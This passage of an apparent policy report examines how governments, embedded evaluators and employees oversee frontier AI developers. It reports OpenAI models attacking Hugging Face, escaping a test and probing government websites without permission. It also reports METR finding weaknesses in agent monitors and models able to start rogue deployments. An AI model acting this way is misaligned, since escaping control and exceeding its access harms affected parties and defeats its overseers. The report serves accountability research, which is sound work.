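| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
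| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-deployment risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how the law defines one. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less damage than that, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, but the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that have not been put on the market. The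 main model in the attack was an internal prototype, so this exemption might have applied.

A reporting deadline also helps only after a company has recognised an incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its staff had first seen, so a 72-hour rule would not have made its report much earlier.

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. California's law could still be influential because so many frontier developers are based in the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Reports made under the law are confidential, but from 2027 the state's disaster agency must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

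### Proposals for compulsory review

Congress came close to debating stronger powers in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a draft that would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so California could not have made up for a weak federal regulator. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

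Two other bills failed to get a fast-track vote that month because Republican senators objected, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One, from the Democrat Mark Warner, would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. The other was the Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Anadolu Agency covers in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Such an objection doesn't permanently defeat a bill, and Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner intended to continue.

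When the White House presented the voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

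Britain may move faster. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In mid-November the institute still relied on companies' consent. Even with the new power, British officials might struggle to enter a data centre in Texas if the company and the US government refused. Their leverage would probably come from the company's wish to do business in Britain.

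### What a government knows that a rival doesn't

A government can combine a test result with secret intelligence. Suppose a test finds that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system. A rival developer would see this as one more alarming score, but an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state has been trying to break into those systems and lacks the skills, which would make the finding much more urgent. Agencies that work on biological or nuclear weapons also know which steps are hardest, so they can tell whether a model's answer would help a weapon-maker or merely sounds expert. The AI Office has less of this advantage, because the EU relies mostly on its member countries for intelligence.

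A government can also compare reports from different companies. If three developers each discover that a supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet, each may treat it as an isolated mistake. An agency that receives all three reports can see a problem with how the industry runs its tests and warn the developers that haven't checked their own.

Competition law is also less of an obstacle, because a government can examine two rivals' unreleased models without either company learning about the other's, provided its staff keep the information confidential.

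Governments are sometimes victims as well. Lau and colleagues report that in 2026 OpenAI's models accessed or probed US and Australian government websites without permission. The agencies that run those sites hold server logs that no AI developer controls, and could compare them with OpenAI's account of what happened.

Without compulsory access, a safety institute mostly sees the models that developers choose to submit, when they choose to submit them. Testing before release comes too late to prevent damage that a model does during training or internal deployment. Government testers can also cause accidents. Narayan told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had itself reported at least one of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had intended. Giving more monitors access to powerful models creates more places where something can go wrong.

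### The price of goodwill

An institute that needs a developer's consent to test its models has a reason to keep its criticism private. In a hypothetical case, an institute tests four models a year from one developer and finds five flaws in each, which the developer quietly fixes. The institute then finds something worse and considers publishing it. If there is a 50 percent chance that the developer would respond by ending its access, publishing would mean an average of 10 fewer fixes over the next year. The institute might reasonably decide to stay quiet, and so might its successor in the same position the following year. A legal right of access would remove the dilemma, because the developer couldn't retaliate by shutting the institute out.

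Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. If it became a regulator, developers might share less with it than they do with a technical partner, and it would need strong powers to make up for that loss.

Governments also depend on industry for expertise. In October 2026, the US Center's partner Scale AI published a test of how far models could help with dangerous chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) presents the test as a tool for government agencies. Scale knows how to build such tests, but it also sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025.

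Staff also move between the institutes and the developers. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming the UK institute's chief technology officer, and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, led safety work at the US institute before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Their experience is valuable, but an official who hopes for a better-paid job at a developer may be reluctant to offend a future employer. A long ban on officials taking such jobs would reduce this problem, but would also make it harder to recruit people who already accept lower pay to work in government.

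### Ministers, legislators and the Pentagon

In Britain, ministers control the institute and Parliament can question them about it. This accountability worked, for example, when Narayan's statement disclosed an embarrassing fact about the government's own testers. The institute also wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day. But the institute has no independent legal status to protect it if ministers dislike its findings.

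The US Center is in a weaker position. ABC News reports that the Center's director was hired and fired within days in April, that a replacement resigned after a few months, and that officials were later asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings, while supporters think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. In August, Congress asked why the Center had stopped publishing reports that it used to release routinely.

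Both governments also want things from AI other than safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Trump's June order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. In Britain, until September 2026, Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), her work in government included establishing zones to attract investment in AI. She was therefore helping both to promote the industry and to examine its products, though nothing suggests that this influenced any test.

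The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how sharply a government's interests can conflict with a developer's safety rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, agreeing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The NSA, which decides which models the government should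 examine before release, is part of the Pentagon, so a developer that submits an unreleased model for a safety test is giving it to a department that may also be its customer or its opponent in court.

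## What can outside evaluators see when the developer invites them in?

A developer that doesn't want a competitor or a government examining its unreleased models can invite an independent organisation to do it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests miss problems that arise earlier in development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this, since it hopes to do the work itself.

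### Who pays METR, and what has it found?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times the US Center's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years.

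METR accepts a great deal of free use of the companies' models. It could probably pay for that if it had to, but no donor can buy it inside access to Anthropic. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers, as does a safety institute without legal powers.

Even short visits have exposed weaknesses. In an exercise published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

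A broader METR study in May covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary, the study found that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which a model pursues its own goals, such as getting more computing power. The warning came about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

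### A weak argument for a plausible conclusion

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

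Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A small sample is a problem even when everybody in it agrees. If 18 percent of a company's researchers thought a model could do their job, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 15 researchers in a sample would say it could not.

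METR also found that Anthropic's argument had left out the danger that a model could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field. Reviewers of an unreleased model wouldn't have that kind of evidence.

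The reviewers also couldn't vouch for everything behind the report. Anthropic had relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. METR was judging Anthropic's written argument, a much narrower task than auditing the company. It had acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

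Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows why reviewers need to see the private version. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

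METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Offices, badges and laptops

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same.

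Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it, or who should fund them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably meets that condition, because $1 billion over five years is well under 1 percent of its revenue. But the investment could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business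 that will lead the evaluations.

METR's team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) describes the team's terms in a Ukrainian-language article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Team members can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

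These terms are much better than those of an earlier agreement, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, though it did neither.

### What METR saw and couldn't publish

METR's most ambitious assessment of Anthropic began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and lasted eleven weeks. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the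 true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check this estimate properly. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because competitors could copy the ways Anthropic speeds up its research. But the redactions mean that METR knows far more than it can show, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

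Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The public could have compared the result with Anthropic's promises.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Because of this conflict of interest, a colleague who did not share it reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

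### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire cover specific projects. Each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its project needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

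METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

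Apollo will place six people in OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

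Apollo faces a tighter restriction on publishing what staff tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a manager cut a safety test short. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

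Apollo Research's projects follow the method in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes a claim about safety and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to test and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator could therefore have full access and still not know what a good result looks like. Access is still worthwhile, because better methods will need evidence that only the companies have.

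### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does something similar at nuclear plants, where it has based its own inspectors since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

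| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | NRC inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | NRC |
| Basis for access | Agreement | Agreement | Federal rules |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Usually up to seven years per inspector |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using staff interviews | NRC withholds sensitive information, such as security details |
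| After a bad finding | Anthropic decides what to change | OpenAI decides what to change | NRC can order changes, impose fines or close the plant |

The NRC has normally moved inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates. The industry pays for most of this through fees to the NRC, but a plant can't choose its inspector or withhold its fees because it dislikes the one assigned.

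Inspectors who work on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over several years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors were based at the plant.

Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators. Few people have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI after a year would bring a lot of confidential knowledge. A seven-year rotation period would also be far too long. METR's team member received a job offer much sooner than that, so a ban on joining the evaluated company for a year or two might work better than rotation.

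### Four layers and no regulator

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, treats outside evaluation as one part of a larger system. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the signatories. Mascellino describes four layers that each company should set up:

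- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved, including the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

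The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators. The auditor reports to the board committee. METR and Apollo can also publish their findings, but only because their own agreements allow it. After a bad report, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord created no new legal requirements and set no penalty for a company that doesn't.

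The committee's independence will also vary. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors who would have to confront him over a bad audit depend on him for their seats.

Supporters see the accord as responsible self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord got six competitors to accept outside audits in principle without waiting for Congress. It also left open whether the four layers could become law.

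Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had warned that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Bogen calls for measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. Rubio-Licht goes further and argues that a developer whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators.

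### When the auditor stops working for the audited

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the factory's business.

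The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly chose 233 factories for a new system, while the others hired auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then back-checked the auditors' work by repeating some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

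Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors were missing nearly nine in ten violators. Many of their readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that their incentives were the problem.

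The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks.

Parts of this system would suit AI. An independent body could collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign the evaluators, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests or reread a sample of the logs. Central payment would matter most for commercial evaluators such as Accenture. METR already refuses the companies' money, so it would gain more from central assignment, because a developer could no longer punish an honest report by inviting a different evaluator next time. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could assign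 evaluators as well as certify auditors, but it would then need to be independent of the three developers setting it up.

Other parts would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same job, but AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators, some of whom specialise in a single risk. An engineer can remeasure the dust from a chimney and compare the two numbers, but two competent AI evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model was scheming. A back-check could therefore lead to an evaluator being punished for a judgement that was unusual but honest.

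Gujarat's regulator could also order a factory to close or have its electricity cut off. It learned from truthful audits where to use those powers, and factory owners knew this. In the United States, an equally truthful report on an AI developer would go to a committee of the developer's own board.

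## What can employees see, and are they free to report it?

Employees see some things that even an embedded evaluator may never learn about. They use unreleased models every day, know which tests their team skipped, and attend the meetings where someone decides to prioritize the launch date.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A Chinese-language summary of the report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the two employees said the company introduced no extra controls. Employees also said that OpenAI's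 president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made many of the everyday security decisions, with little involvement from Sam Altman. Outsiders could have tested OpenAI's public models for years without learning any of this. OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

The two employees look prescient now, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other emails warned of problems that never happened. An executive who receives fifty warnings a year may struggle to pick out the two that matter.

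Each employee also sees only part of the company. An engineer may notice that a test is missing from a report and not know that another team ran it. At OpenAI, staff saw models exchanging messages in May 2026, but the leaders handling the July response did not know about this evidence. Few employees can compare their company with a competitor unless they have worked at both.

### From exit agreements to open letters

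Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

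That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

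Two years later, far more employees were willing to speak. On 28 July 2026, staff at several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). The signatories wrote that companies were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

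akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names on the first day. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. But the statement is weak evidence that employees are free to disagree with their employers, because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it too. Even with that support from the top, 267 people, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, while others may simply have wanted to avoid publicity.

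### A general warning or a specific breach?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

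Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

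This is a general warning, whereas the two OpenAI employees reported something specific. An investigator could check their claim by finding out who was monitoring which tests, and executives could have fixed the problem that week. There is no similar way to check a prediction that a company will cut corners. But Coxon could publish his warning without revealing confidential information, and could reasonably expect readers to understand it.

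Readers can't verify a general warning, so they tend to look at what the speaker gave up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he could still be wrong about the risk. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

The general warning attracted much more attention than the specific one, which had come months earlier and, by the employees' account, changed nothing. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), whose reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Four days after the post, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. The resignation may have led him to publish it sooner, but so may the summer's cyberattacks and the July statement.

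### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when OpenAI let them examine internal records of the attack. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that it offered no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had tried to get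 the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied retaliating. It said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company called its investigation thorough. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including to keep working with outside evaluators.

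Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reasons to punish people who mishandle secrets, but it could also use the same rules as a pretext to get rid of a critic. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the two events were unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

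Colleagues who think there is even a 10 percent chance that OpenAI fired the three for talking to METR may talk to METR less. This matters for embedded evaluation because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on model development until independent oversight existed.

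Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is largely true of problems that never leave the company, but slightly too strong as a general claim, because Hugging Face was the first to announce the July attack.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

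| | California SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with information from work | Employees; the 2026 amendment adds contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security; violations of federal law |
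| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited circumstances | The company or the government |
| Main remedies | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | Set by each country; the employer must prove that a dismissal had another cause | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

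The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports through an encrypted system that lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries and probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing that engineer.

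SB 53 limits both which employees it protects and which reports. Coxon might not have qualified, because his job was to train models rather than manage their risks. The law also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. The OpenAI employees' emails to executives might have counted as protected reports, but their later conversations with The New York Times would not have, and neither would a researcher's conversation with METR.

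SB 53 helps employees prove retaliation. An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal wins unless the company can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Without this rule, the employee would have to prove what the managers were thinking, and the managers hold most of the evidence.

### Dangerous but legal

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show a gap in existing whistleblower protections. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the model might escape from its test and had warned a government agency. Most US whistleblower laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and running a badly isolated test may not have broken any law, so it is unclear whether any of them would have protected the employee. Federal government employees can report a "substantial and specific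 danger" even if nobody has broken the law, and Grassley's act would extend that standard to AI companies.

In California, an employee can already report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could contribute to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. An employee could have argued that the next escape might be much worse, but would have risked a court disagreeing.

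SB 53 also narrows the gap in a way that Sayidali and colleagues don't mention. Because large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, breaking a promise in one can also break the law. If a company promises two weeks of testing before it uses a new model internally and stops after three days, a covered employee can report a violation without having to predict a catastrophe. But if the company promises only "appropriate testing", the employee would struggle to show that it broke its promise, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

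Even Grassley's act would do little for someone like Coxon, because a worry about where the whole industry is heading is substantial but not specific. Employees who want to voice such worries depend mainly on their contracts and their employer's tolerance.

### What developers promise their staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must normally inform its officers and directors every three months. Companies can promise more than this minimum.

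In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic were among those that had not. OpenAI's policy gives staff a hotline they can use anonymously and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith.

Anthropic had published some of its commitments elsewhere, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, and that complaints about that officer could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That last promise is important because people who have left the company can't use its internal reporting channel.

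These documents are easier to compare than what happens after someone makes a report. The two OpenAI employees reached top executives directly, which most hotlines can't offer, but without success. A better comparison would use the number of reports each company received, how many it confirmed, what it changed, and how many of the reporters still worked there a year later. A company that received enough reports could publish those figures without identifying anyone.

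### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, and industry regulators and the media 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent, although finding fraud was much closer to their job.

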